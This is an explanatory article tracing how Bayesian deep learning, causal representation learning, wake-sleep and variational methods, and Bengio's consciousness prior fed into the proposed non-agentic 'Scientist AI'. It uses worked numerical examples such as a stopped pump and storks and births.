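# Origins of scientist AI in Bayesian deep learning and causal representation research

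## The idea and the concepts behind it

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would explain the world and estimate how probable statements about it are, without having goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, first outlined it in 2023 in *AI Scientists*, where he compared the system to a theoretical physicist who reads all the literature, comes up with theories and never runs an experiment. Such a system might provide the knowledge of a very capable AI without the danger of one that acts on goals its makers never intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) turned the outline into a research plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revised it. Much of the design is still theoretical. For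 example, the 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that prepares the training data but gives no finished algorithm.

Most of the technical ingredients come from research that Bengio and others had done for different reasons. Some of it used neural networks to approximate probability calculations that are too long to do exactly. Bengio had also spent years on getting networks to reason in slow, deliberate steps. Work on causality contributed the idea that a theory should record what causes what, so that it still holds when conditions change. From 2021 on, generative flow networks (GFlowNets) offered a way to train a network to build theories piece by piece and produce each one with a frequency proportional to its score. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists GFlowNets as one potential implementation, so it is still open how much a finished system would depend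 on them.

### Weighing theories

A theory, or hypothesis, is a candidate explanation of the data. It may take the form of a diagram of causes, a program or a set of statements. Usually several theories fit, and Bayesian inference is the standard recipe for dividing belief among them. It needs two numbers for each theory. The prior is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and the likelihood is the probability of seeing exactly these data if the theory is true. Multiplying them and rescaling gives the posterior, the theory's probability once the data are in:

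P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator, P(data), is the sum of prior times likelihood over every theory considered. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues chose a prior that formalizes Occam's razor by making a theory's prior probability fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts about a thousand times less probable, and the data must favor it by the same factor to make the two equally probable. The prior also depends on the language used to write the theories, since a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of language open.

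Suppose a pump stopped overnight and an engineer wants to know whether restarting it is dangerous. She has the pump's log and three theories about why it stopped.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the log | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm if she restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A power cut stopped it | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A worn switch stopped it | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
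| A blocked outlet stopped it | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The cause of the stoppage is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observed but that one infers because it helps explain the observations. Latent variables are important to Scientist AI because it is meant to treat the truth of a claim as one. The data show that somebody wrote a sentence, but the system has to infer whether the sentence is true.

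The engineer wants to know the probability of harm, and she needs a theory of the pump only to estimate it. The Bayesian answer is the posterior predictive, which averages the probability of harm under every theory, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. Here that is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.093, and nearly all of it comes from a theory she considers only 10% likely. If she used only the most probable theory, she would get 0. Under a rule that forbids any action with a probability of harm above one in fifty, she would restart the pump if she relied on that theory alone, but not if she used the average.

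The averaged and single-theory estimates also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose she finds a high pressure reading that is ten times as probable under the blockage theory as under either of the others. The posterior probability of the blockage theory rises to about 0.53, and the averaged estimate of harm goes from 0.093 to about 0.48. The single-theory estimate jumps from 0 to 0.9, because the blockage theory is now the most probable.

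Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) lists confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things humanity cannot risk from a superintelligent AI. The 0 in this example is such a prediction. He and his co-authors argue that ordinary training invites these errors. Maximum likelihood, the usual objective, rewards a network for fitting the data. If two explanations fit equally well, a network that puts all its belief in one scores as well as a network that divides its belief between them. This argument is based on the form of the objective, not on measurements of how often real models commit to one explanation, but it explains why the proposal starts from Bayesian averaging rather than a better-fitting predictor.

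### When the theories multiply

P(data) is a sum over every theory. With three theories the sum takes a minute, but the number of possible theories grows very quickly as variables are added. A theory that states only which variable directly causes which can be drawn as a diagram of arrows between the variables, with no loops. Two variables allow three such diagrams: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or no arrow. Three variables allow 25, and five allow 29,281. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, computed an exact posterior by listing all 29,281 and put the limit of exhaustive listing at five variables. Six variables give 3,781,503 diagrams, and ten give about 4 × 10^18. Cleverer exact methods can handle somewhat more variables, but they have drawbacks. For a data set on 11 proteins, earlier researchers had obtained exact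 probabilities for individual arrows, but their method gave no distribution over whole diagrams.

Even with one theory fixed, answering a question can be hard. The 2025 paper uses wet grass as its example. It is easy to estimate the probability that the grass is wet given that it is raining, but harder to estimate the probability that it is raining given that the grass is wet. Snow, sleet or a sprinkler would also have wetted the grass, and the calculation has to add up every combination of the things the question left out. Thirty unmentioned yes-or-no facts make more than a billion combinations. Computer scientists call such a calculation intractable because no computer could finish it in useful time, even though the formula is known.

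So any practical system has to approximate, and Bengio chooses a neural network that does most of the computation once, during training, and then answers quickly (amortized inference). Such a network may give almost no weight to a theory whose true posterior is substantial, an error called a missing mode. If a network missed the blocked-outlet theory from the pump example, the two remaining theories would split the probability two to one, and the estimate of harm would drop from 0.093 to about 0.003, with no sign of the error in the output. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that nothing short of trying every possible theory guarantees finding all the good ones.

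A system can also spend more time on a hard question after receiving it. The scientist AI proposal compares a single pass through a neural network to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1, which is fast, intuitive thought. It compares writing out intermediate explanations, which a network can check before it produces a probability, to System 2, which is slow, deliberate thought.

### Cause, correlation and what observation leaves open

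The diagrams in the count above are causal graphs. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect, and each variable has a causal mechanism, the rule that produces it from its direct causes. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, a survey with Bengio among its authors, write the probability of everything happening together as a product of these mechanisms:

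P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ)

An intervention is an outside change to one or more variables that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. In the simplest kind, the experimenter fixes a variable at a chosen value, which cuts the arrows leading into it, and everything downstream responds as usual. Observing that a variable has a certain value can change the probabilities of other variables differently from setting it to that value. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example that observing smoke changes the probability of fire, while making smoke with a smoke machine need not.

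With only two variables and no further assumptions, one cannot tell from the data which way a causal arrow points. Schölkopf and his co-authors use the example of storks and human births, which are correlated across Europe. Suppose that 30 percent of regions have many storks and many births, 10 percent have many storks and few births, 20 percent have few storks and many births, and 40 percent have few of either (the figures are invented). Someone who believes that storks bring babies can say that 40 percent of regions have many storks, and that many births follow in three quarters of those and in one third of the rest. Someone who believes that babies attract storks can say that 50 percent of regions have many births, and that many storks follow in 60 percent of those and in 20 percent of the rest. Both descriptions multiply out to exactly the same four percentages. A third person, who thinks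 economic development drives both, can match them too. All three theories give the data the same likelihood, so surveying more regions in the same way will not help to choose between them.

An intervention would separate them:

| Theory | Regions with many births after someone fills every region with storks | Regions with many storks after someone raises births everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Storks cause births | 75% | 40% |
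| Births cause storks | 50% | 60% |
| Something else causes both | 50% | 40% |

Observation can reveal more about the causal graph when there are three or more variables, because graphs can then differ in their conditional independences, meaning which variables stop carrying information about each other once a third is known. If X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃, then X₁ and X₃ are independent given X₂. The same holds if both arrows are reversed, so this pattern cannot distinguish those two graphs. If both arrows point at X₂, then X₁ and X₃ are independent when X₂ is unknown and generally become dependent once it is known. A Markov equivalence class is a set of graphs that imply exactly the same conditional independences. Observation can often identify the class, but picking out one graph within it takes interventions or extra assumptions, for example about the mathematical form of the mechanisms.

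When two theories give the data the same likelihood, the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data arrives. Bengio made the general point in the 2023 essay that even an infinite data set is compatible with many causal theories unless it includes experiments on every causal variable, and some variables, such as the position of the sun, are beyond our control. Only one of these theories is correct, and they may disagree about whether an action is safe. If a system settled on a wrong one, more data of the same kind would not correct it. This supports averaging over all of them, as the Bayesian system does, although the relative weights of theories that the data cannot distinguish depend on the prior, which people choose.

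### Agents and world models

A world model is the part of a system that represents how the world works. In the 2025 design, it produces the weighted theories, and a second network, the inference machine, answers questions in agreement with them. An agent is a system that chooses its outputs to bring about particular outcomes. The 2025 paper divides agency into affordances (the actions open to the system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it), all of which come in degrees. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. According to the paper, an image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one trained with double the penalty for errors on cats does. LawZero, the organisation that now develops Scientist AI, describes its approach on its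 *Research* page as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

*Math for AI safety* presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt which holds, roughly, that an agent able to keep succeeding when the mechanisms around it change must contain a causal model of them. A thermostat needs no such model, because it works only while its surroundings stay as they are. The Scientist AI proposal depends on the converse being false, so that a system can have a world model without being an agent. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that a system can forecast what a liar will say, or what will follow from publishing its own forecast, without having a stake in the result, provided its training never rewarded it for the effects of its answers.

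## Bayesian neural networks and trained inference, 1992 to 2015

Researchers have applied Bayes' rule to neural networks in two ways. The first treats the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as uncertain. Each setting of the weights counts as a theory, and the prediction is an average over many settings. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed this approach in the 1990s. The second treats hidden causes in the world as uncertain, such as what stopped a pump, and trains a network to estimate the probabilities of those causes from observations. That network's weights are fixed once training ends.

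Scientist AI descends mainly from trained inference of this latter kind. Its theories are about the world rather than a network's weights, and its inference machine is itself a trained network. The work on weights is still relevant because it tested one of the hopes behind the proposal, that Bayesian averaging makes a system cautious when it encounters something new.

### A posterior over weights

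In a Bayesian neural network, the prior for each weight is usually a bell curve (a Gaussian) centered on zero. The rest works as in the pump example, with weight settings in place of the three theories. Modern networks have millions of weights, so nobody can compute the average exactly. In 1992, MacKay used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a single bell curve around one good setting. In 1995, Neal applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over a landscape shaped by the posterior, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). Each position the particle visits is a sample weight setting, and if the simulation runs long enough, settings appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

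HMC takes a great deal of computation, and *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of sampling methods, concedes that the common samplers often got stuck among improbable settings. Most researchers therefore used approximations that needed less computation. When one of these did badly, it was hard to tell whether Bayesian averaging or the approximation was at fault.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to remove that doubt by running HMC without regard to how much computation it took. They took a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran three separate HMC simulations on 512 of Google's AI chips. They kept 240 weight settings from each simulation, 720 in all. Each setting took 70,248 steps, and every step needed a pass through all the data, so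 the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. The three simulations passed a standard test of agreement on about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities, although some individual weights still differed between them. The predictions were thus close to the true Bayesian average, but not exact.

On ordinary test pictures, the HMC average was more accurate than a single conventional network and a deep ensemble, which averaged the predictions of 50 separately trained networks. The researchers then tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test pictures with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. This is a distribution shift, meaning that the inputs differ from the training inputs, though here the correct labels stay the same. The HMC average came last among the methods, both in accuracy and in a score that drops steeply for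 confident mistakes. On the most heavily damaged pictures, even a single ordinary network beat it. However, it did slightly better than the ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from those in other data sets by how confident its predictions were.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) published the explanation two months later in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They start from the worst case, heavily pixelated pictures, on which the HMC average got 44 percent right and a single conventional network 69 percent. They trace the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every picture, so their value is always zero. Any weight on such a pixel is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the fit. The likelihood is then the same for every value of that weight, so its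 posterior equals its prior. HMC therefore draws the weight at random from the prior's bell curve. Conventional training looks for the single most probable setting and puts the weight at zero, where the prior peaks. If noise later brightens the corner, it has no effect on the conventional network but adds a random number to each sampled network's calculation.

The random numbers cancel out in the average of linear models, but generally not in that of neural networks, which pass their sums through a nonlinear function. This is commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the corner pixel has brightness 1, and half of the sampled networks multiply it by 1 and half by −1, the average is 0 without the ReLU. With the ReLU, half of the networks give 1 and half give 0, so the average is 0.5. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever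 the training inputs obey an exact linear relation, and a black corner is the simplest case.

As in the stork example, the data didn't determine the answer, so it depended on the prior, which here was noise. When Izmailov and colleagues narrowed the prior in the directions in which the training inputs did not vary, the Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles, but they still did worse than a single conventional network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. HMC also requires so much computation that these experiments were limited to small networks.

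Newer work has not settled how general the problem is. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) reports that HMC was generally the worst method on CIFAR-10-C, and that a sampler with similar predictions but less computation also got sharply worse as the images became more corrupted. By contrast, *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that HMC with ReLU kept its accuracy better when test inputs came from regions missing from the training data, though an approximation needing much less computation overtook it in wide networks. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues found that ensembles of Bayesian networks did better than plain ensembles on unfamiliar data, but did worse on familiar data once the ensembles were large. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*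 (2025) makes the prior depend on the new input, so that uncertainty grows far from the training data, and reports gains in both accuracy and calibration. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine methods on sleep recordings and still describes the question as unsettled.

So averaging over theories produces caution only if the theories that fit the data are sensible, which depends on the prior. Scientist AI's prior favors theories with short descriptions. A theory that attaches arbitrary numbers to irrelevant details would have a long description, so Scientist AI might avoid this failure, but neither set of HMC experiments used such a prior.

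### The Helmholtz machine and wake-sleep

Neal also worked on trained inference, as one of the four researchers behind the Helmholtz machine. *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) named the machine after the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who held that perception relies on a model of how sensations arise. *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (Hinton, Dayan and colleagues, 1995) gave a simple method for training the machine.

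A Helmholtz machine consists of two networks that run in opposite directions through the same layers of on-off units. The generative network runs from the top down. It sets the top units at random, uses their states to set the probabilities for the layer below, and continues down the layers until it produces a picture. In one test problem, the top unit determined whether a picture would contain horizontal or vertical bars, and the next layer determined which bars would appear. The states of these hidden units are latent variables, and the generative network is a theory of how they give rise to the data. The recognition network runs from the bottom up and estimates the hidden states behind a given picture.

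Exact inference would have to cover every combination of hidden states. The network that Hinton and colleagues trained on handwritten digits had 80 hidden units, which allow more than 10^24 combinations for each picture. The recognition network instead produces a guess at the hidden states in a single pass, which is a form of amortized inference.

Training alternates between two phases:

- **Wake.** The recognition network takes a real picture and samples hidden states for it. The algorithm treats these states as if they were the true ones and adjusts the generative weights to make the whole combination, hidden states and picture, more probable.
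- **Sleep.** The generative network runs on its own and produces a "fantasy" picture. The hidden states behind this picture are known, because the network has just used them to make it. The algorithm adjusts the recognition weights so that they would be more likely to recover those states.

Each network thus supplies the training targets for the other, so the pictures need no labels. Hinton and colleagues trained a separate machine on each of the ten digits and classified a new digit by finding the machine that could describe it in the fewest bits. The error rate was 4.8 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for matching each digit to its nearest neighbor in the training set and 5.6 percent for a conventionally trained network. The conventional network did worse even though they had tuned it on the test data.

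### The evidence lower bound and the two directions of error

There is a flaw in the sleep phase, and to see it one needs the quantity that the whole procedure should be improving. Write x for the data, h for the hidden states, p for the probabilities under the generative network and q(h | x) for the recognition network's guess. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x) = p(x, h) / p(h | x) for any h. Taking logarithms, and then adding and subtracting log q(h | x), gives

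log p(x) = log [p(x, h) / q(h | x)] + log [q(h | x) / p(h | x)]

The left side does not depend on h, so it stays the same if one averages both sides over hidden states drawn from q:

log p(x) = Σ q(h | x) log [p(x, h) / q(h | x)] + KL(q‖p)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ q(h | x) log [q(h | x) / p(h | x)]. It measures how far the guess q is from the true posterior p(h | x), and it is never negative. The first term on the right therefore cannot exceed log p(x). Statisticians call p(x) the evidence, so this term is called the evidence lower bound. It is useful because one can estimate it without knowing the true posterior, and any change to q that raises it reduces the divergence by the same amount.

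Hinton and colleagues give an example in which a picture has two possible explanations and each takes 4 bits to describe, so p(x, h) is 1/16 for each. Then p(x) is 1/8, which corresponds to 3 bits, and the true posterior gives each explanation a probability of 0.5. If q also gives 0.5 to each, the bound is tight and the picture takes 3 bits to describe. If q puts all its probability on one explanation, the picture takes 4 bits. The extra bit is the divergence, 1 × log (1 / 0.5) = log 2.

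The KL divergence is not symmetric. With p and q swapped, the same mistake gives a divergence of 0.5 × log (0.5 / 1) + 0.5 × log (0.5 / 0), which is infinite. The table shows how the gap between the two directions grows as q gives less probability to one of the explanations.

| Probabilities under q | KL(q‖p), in bits | KL(p‖q), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
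| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 1.00 | 8.97 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | infinite |

When a method minimizes KL(q‖p), missing an explanation that has half of the true probability adds at most one bit to the divergence here. Both directions are still zero when q equals p, so a sufficiently flexible network could minimize either one without missing an explanation. Problems arise when the network cannot represent p. The recognition network in a Helmholtz machine, for example, sets the units within a layer independently of one another. Suppose that either unit a or unit b explains the picture, but not both. Independent units cannot express "one or the other". Putting any probability on "both" or "neither" makes KL(q‖p) infinite, because the true posterior gives those combinations zero probability. Its minimum is one bit, reached by picking a or b and dropping the other. The minimum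 of KL(p‖q) is also one bit, reached by turning each unit on with probability 0.5. This keeps both explanations but puts half of the probability on impossible combinations.

The sleep phase trains q on hidden states drawn from p, which amounts to minimizing KL(p‖q). Hinton and colleagues acknowledge in a note that this reverses the terms in their cost function, which uses KL(q‖p). In this sense the sleep phase minimizes the wrong divergence, and a sleep step can lower the bound that the wake phase is meant to raise. The sleep phase also averages over the model's fantasies instead of real pictures, and early in training these look very different from the data. However, minimizing KL(p‖q) is safer if the concern is that q will miss an explanation altogether.

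Hinton and colleagues argue that the method can work despite the restriction to independent units, because the wake phase also changes the generative network. Of two generative networks that give the data equal probability, training tends to favor the one whose posterior the recognition network can match more closely. On the bars problem, the remaining divergence was only 0.08 bits. The drawback is that the method then selects a theory partly because the recognition network can match its posterior, which is not evidence that the theory is true.

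### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling, in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), and Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, dropped the separate phases and trained both networks on the evidence lower bound. The resulting model is the variational autoencoder. Since p(x, h) = p(h) × p(x | h), one can rewrite the bound as

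Σ q(h | x) log p(x | h) − KL(q(h | x)‖p(h))

The first part rewards the model if the generative network can reconstruct the data from the hidden values that the recognition network proposes. The second part keeps those proposals close to the prior on the hidden values. In Kingma and Welling's version, both the prior and the recognition network's output are bell curves, as the tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains.

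The recognition network is difficult to improve because its output feeds a random draw. It outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the hidden value h is drawn from that bell curve. Ordinary training requires knowing how the score would change with μ and σ, but a random draw cannot be differentiated. The reparameterization trick instead draws a number ε from a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, then sets h = μ + σε. For a given ε, h is now an ordinary function of μ and σ. Raising μ by a small amount raises h by the same amount, and raising σ changes h by ε times as much, so the score can be differentiated with respect to both in the usual way.

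The trick can give much more precise estimates than an older method. Suppose the score is h², μ is 3 and σ is 1. The average score is μ² + σ², which changes with μ at a rate of 6. With the trick, each draw estimates this rate as 2h, which averages 6 and has a standard deviation of 2. The older method multiplies each draw's score by the rate at which the draw's log-probability changes with μ. Its estimates also average 6, but their standard deviation is about 15, so it needs about 55 times as many draws to be equally precise.

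The reparameterization trick needs hidden values that can change by small amounts, but an arrow in a causal graph is either present or absent. Variational autoencoders also minimize KL(q‖p), so a single bell curve used to approximate a posterior with two separate peaks tends to fit only one of them. More flexible networks have since eased this second limitation. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), for example, trains a network that gradually transforms draws from a simple distribution into draws from the posterior, a method intended specifically for posteriors with several peaks.

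### Reweighted wake-sleep

The discrete case matters most for theories made of statements or arrows, and Bengio's group in Montreal took it up. *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (Bornschein and Bengio, 2014) returned to the Helmholtz machine and drew several guesses from the recognition network instead of one. The method starts from the fact that p(x) equals the average of p(x, h) / q(h | x) over hidden states drawn from q. In the 4-bit example, if q gives the two explanations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratios are about 0.069 and 0.625, and 0.9 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.625 comes to 1/8, the correct value. The ratio acts as a weight, so an explanation that q draws too rarely counts for more when it is drawn.

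For each picture, the method draws K sets of hidden states, computes these ratios and rescales them into weights that add up to 1. It then trains the generative network on all K draws in proportion to their weights. With K = 1, the only weight is 1, so this is ordinary wake-sleep. Bornschein and Bengio also use the weighted draws to train the recognition network on real pictures. Like the sleep phase, this minimizes KL(p‖q), but it doesn't rely on fantasies.

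They tested the method on MNIST, scoring each model by the negative log-probability it assigned to new digits, where lower is better. With three layers of 200 units, ordinary wake-sleep scored 101.3 and the reweighted version 90.1. In a separate comparison, training the recognition network only on fantasies gave 93.4, only on real pictures 92.8, and on both 91.9. The estimates are uncertain by about ±0.4, so the first two results are hard to tell apart, but the gain from training on both is clearer. Reweighting made no difference for one shallow model already among the best published.

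They also tested a change that bears more directly on missing explanations, replacing the independent units in the recognition network with units that are set one at a time, so that each can depend on those already set. Such a network can represent "a or b but not both". With a single layer of 200 units, the score improved from 103.1 to 95.0, although the form of the generative network stayed the same. This recognition network is slower because it has to produce its guesses in sequence, which is also how GFlowNets work.

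Even with reweighting, the network can miss an explanation, because the K draws still come from q. Suppose the true posterior is again 0.5 and 0.5, and q gives the neglected explanation a probability of one in a thousand. Five draws will include it about once in 200 tries, but when they do, it receives nearly all of the weight, and q can recover. If q gives it one in a billion, five draws will include it about once in 200 million tries, and training will almost certainly end first. The divergence being minimized is enormous, but it can't be detected from samples that never include the explanation, which is one reason missing modes later became a safety problem for Scientist AI. The sleep phase can reach such an explanation, since it draws hidden states from p, but only if the generative network already produces it together with pictures that resemble the real ones.

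## The consciousness prior and System 2 deep learning, 2017 to 2020

A network trained to infer hidden causes may not find the causes that people think in. One hidden unit may respond to a mixture of the lighting, the viewing angle and the object in a photograph if the mixture helps to reconstruct the pixels. In their review *Representation Learning* (2013), Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent argued that a good representation should disentangle such factors, so that one can read off each separately. Many representations fit the data equally well, so the review listed general assumptions that might steer a network toward the useful ones. One was that good high-level factors depend on one another in simple ways. Bengio's consciousness prior is a more specific form of that assumption.

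### A small thought from a large state

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, began with the fact that people are aware of only a few things at a time and can still combine them into statements that are very likely to be true. By consciousness he meant only this kind of attention and awareness, and he set subjective experience aside. He described a learning agent built from four networks. The representation network F summarizes the agent's situation:

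h_t = F(s_t, h_{t−1})

Here s_t is the observation at time t, and the representation state h_t is a very long list of numbers covering everything the agent currently has information about. F is a recurrent network, which means that it also receives its own previous output. The consciousness network C then picks out a few elements of that state:

c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t)

The conscious state c_t is the content of one thought. It depends on the previous thought and on random noise, z_t, so the same situation can lead to different thoughts, which helps the agent explore several interpretations or plans. C selects elements by attention. In the usual version of attention, each element has a value and a key that identifies it. The network compares each key with a query, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. For example, scores of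 3 and 0 become weights of about 0.95 and 0.05.

The verifier network V compares an earlier thought with the present state, and the network U turns a thought into words:

V(h_t, c_{t−k}) ∈ ℝ

u_t = U(c_t, u_{t−1})

V returns a single number, which might be the probability that the thought from k steps ago is true, given what the agent now knows. In the pump example, h_t would cover everything the engineer can see and remember in the control room, while c_t might hold only the outlet, the blockage and a prediction that the pressure will reach 5 bar. An hour later, V would compare that prediction with the gauge reading, which requires identifying the quantity that was predicted. If the gauge shows 9 bar, a search for similar numbers might never match the reading to the prediction, and the agent would miss its best chance to learn from the error. Bengio therefore suggested that thoughts should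 refer to their variables by name as well as by value.

Predicting concepts can be much easier than predicting pixels. People can often tell whether a pile of blocks will fall off a table without being able to say where each block will land. Sentences, like thoughts, involve only a handful of concepts. Bengio expected that sentences from a human teacher could push the network toward elements that correspond to single words or phrases, although a thought would usually contain more than the corresponding sentence.

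### What attention should choose

If attention selects elements B and the agent uses them to predict later elements A, training can raise log P(A | B), which improves both the prediction and the representation behind it. Bengio acknowledged that this objective cannot train attention itself, because attention would learn to select trivially predictable facts. A prediction that is certain to come true scores log 1 = 0, the maximum. A prediction about the outlet that is right 90 percent of the time, and that the agent makes with 90 percent confidence, averages −0.47 bits. The objective would therefore favor predicting that the pump will still be in the basement tomorrow over this prediction about the outlet.

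Bengio left open which objective was right, but he expected that the agent's reinforcement-learning reward could ultimately supply it. Attention would then learn to choose whatever helps the agent earn reward. He also suggested encouraging varied choices. His 2019 revision of the paper mentions mutual information, which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. This measure would exclude facts that never vary, because they leave no uncertainty to reduce. It would still favor some trivial facts, such as that a pump's color today predicts its color tomorrow, if pumps come in many colors.

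Scientist AI cannot use the reward-based approach, because it must not learn from the effects of its outputs on the world. It still needs some way to choose which of countless true statements to think about. Neither version of Bengio's paper reports an experiment, so the 2017 proposal offers no evidence on how well any of these objectives would work.

### Knowledge in small pieces

When Bengio revised *The Consciousness Prior* in December 2019, he kept the networks and added a memory, m_t, which stores selected thoughts and influences later ones:

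c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, m_{t−1}, z_t)

m_t = M(m_{t−1}, c_t)

The larger change was to make the prior a claim about how high-level concepts depend on one another. Their joint distribution, he proposed, has the form of a sparse factor graph. A factor graph writes the probability of a whole situation S as a product of factors, each of which looks at only some of the variables:

P(S) = f₁(S₁) × f₂(S₂) × … / Z

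Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The graph is sparse if every factor involves only a few variables. For the pump, take five yes-or-no variables: the electricity fails (E), the switch is worn out (W), the outlet is blocked (B), the pump stops (T) and the pressure is high (H). One sparse factorization is

P(E, W, B, T, H) = f₁(E, T) × f₂(W, T) × f₃(B, T) × f₄(B, H) / Z

Each factor corresponds to a sentence:

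| Factor | Statement | Value if true | Value if violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(E, T) | If the electricity fails, the pump stops | 1 | 0.01 |
| f₂(W, T) | If the switch is worn out, the pump stops | 1 | 0.01 |
| f₃(B, T) | If the outlet is blocked, the pump stops | 1 | 0.01 |
| f₄(B, H) | If the outlet is blocked, the pressure is high | 1 | 0.01 |

Adding up the products for all 32 combinations gives Z ≈ 14.09. Once the engineer knows that the pump has stopped, f₁, f₂ and f₃ all equal 1, and only f₄ affects her estimate of a blockage. The probability that the outlet is blocked is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1 percent, if the pressure is normal, and 50 percent if it is high. She needs to hold only two or three variables in mind to work this out, which is how a small conscious state could be enough for reasoning about a large world.

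The reduction in table size grows quickly with the number of variables. For 30 yes-or-no variables, a full table needs about a billion entries, while 60 factors of two variables each need only 240 in total. Two variables per factor are not always enough, though. The four factors above allow the pump to stop without any of the three causes, and ruling that out requires a fifth factor that links T to all three.

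Bengio also assumed that most factors are strong, meaning that they allow confident predictions. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall" makes a confident prediction from very little information, whereas three pixels of a photograph rarely determine a fourth. Much work on variational autoencoders instead assumes that the hidden variables are independent of one another. Bengio pointed out that "knife" and "fork" are separate concepts but far from independent.

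Bengio's main evidence for a sparse factor graph was the form of language and of the facts and rules in older, symbolic AI. This evidence is limited because people can put only part of their knowledge into words. Someone who can ride a bicycle, for example, may be unable to explain how. A sparse factor graph is therefore plausible for the knowledge people can verbalize, and the rest of their knowledge would need another kind of representation.

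### From System 1 to System 2

The revision connected the small conscious state to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, many specialized processes in the brain run in parallel outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all these processes. A process that plans an escape can then react to a fire in the same way whether the person saw or smelled it. Because the workspace holds so little, a difficult problem takes several steps, and Bengio identified this slow, step-by-step processing with Kahneman's System 2.

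That December, Bengio presented the program to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*. He argued that deep learning had so far succeeded mostly at System 1 tasks such as perception, and that attention was a key ingredient for moving to reasoning, planning and causality. He also argued that treating the learner as an agent would help it find good concepts, because an agent has to represent what it can do and what its actions change.

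Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, developed this into a long paper, which they later revised. An inductive bias is any preference that leads a learner to choose one explanation over others that fit the data equally well, so a Bayesian prior is one example. Their concern was distribution shift, the same condition under which averaging over network weights did badly. A rule that a country's output grows 5 percent a year may fit the past well and fail as soon as conditions change, while a law of physics keeps working. A learner can expect to cope with new conditions only if it makes some assumption about what stays the same. They proposed several:

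| Assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| High-level variables mostly correspond to words or phrases | "Fire", whether one sees it or smells it |
| These variables act as causes and effects | Changing the altitude changes the temperature, but not the reverse |
| Most changes begin in one or a few variables | Someone locks a door in a maze |
| Rules are general and apply to many instances | Anyone who is hungry looks for food |
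| Each rule involves few variables | A dropped ball falls |
| The causal chains that matter are short | An event depends directly on one that happened long before |

Bengio's group ran experiments on learning the direction of cause and effect to test the idea about local changes. The group also built networks with a shared workspace of the kind Baars described.

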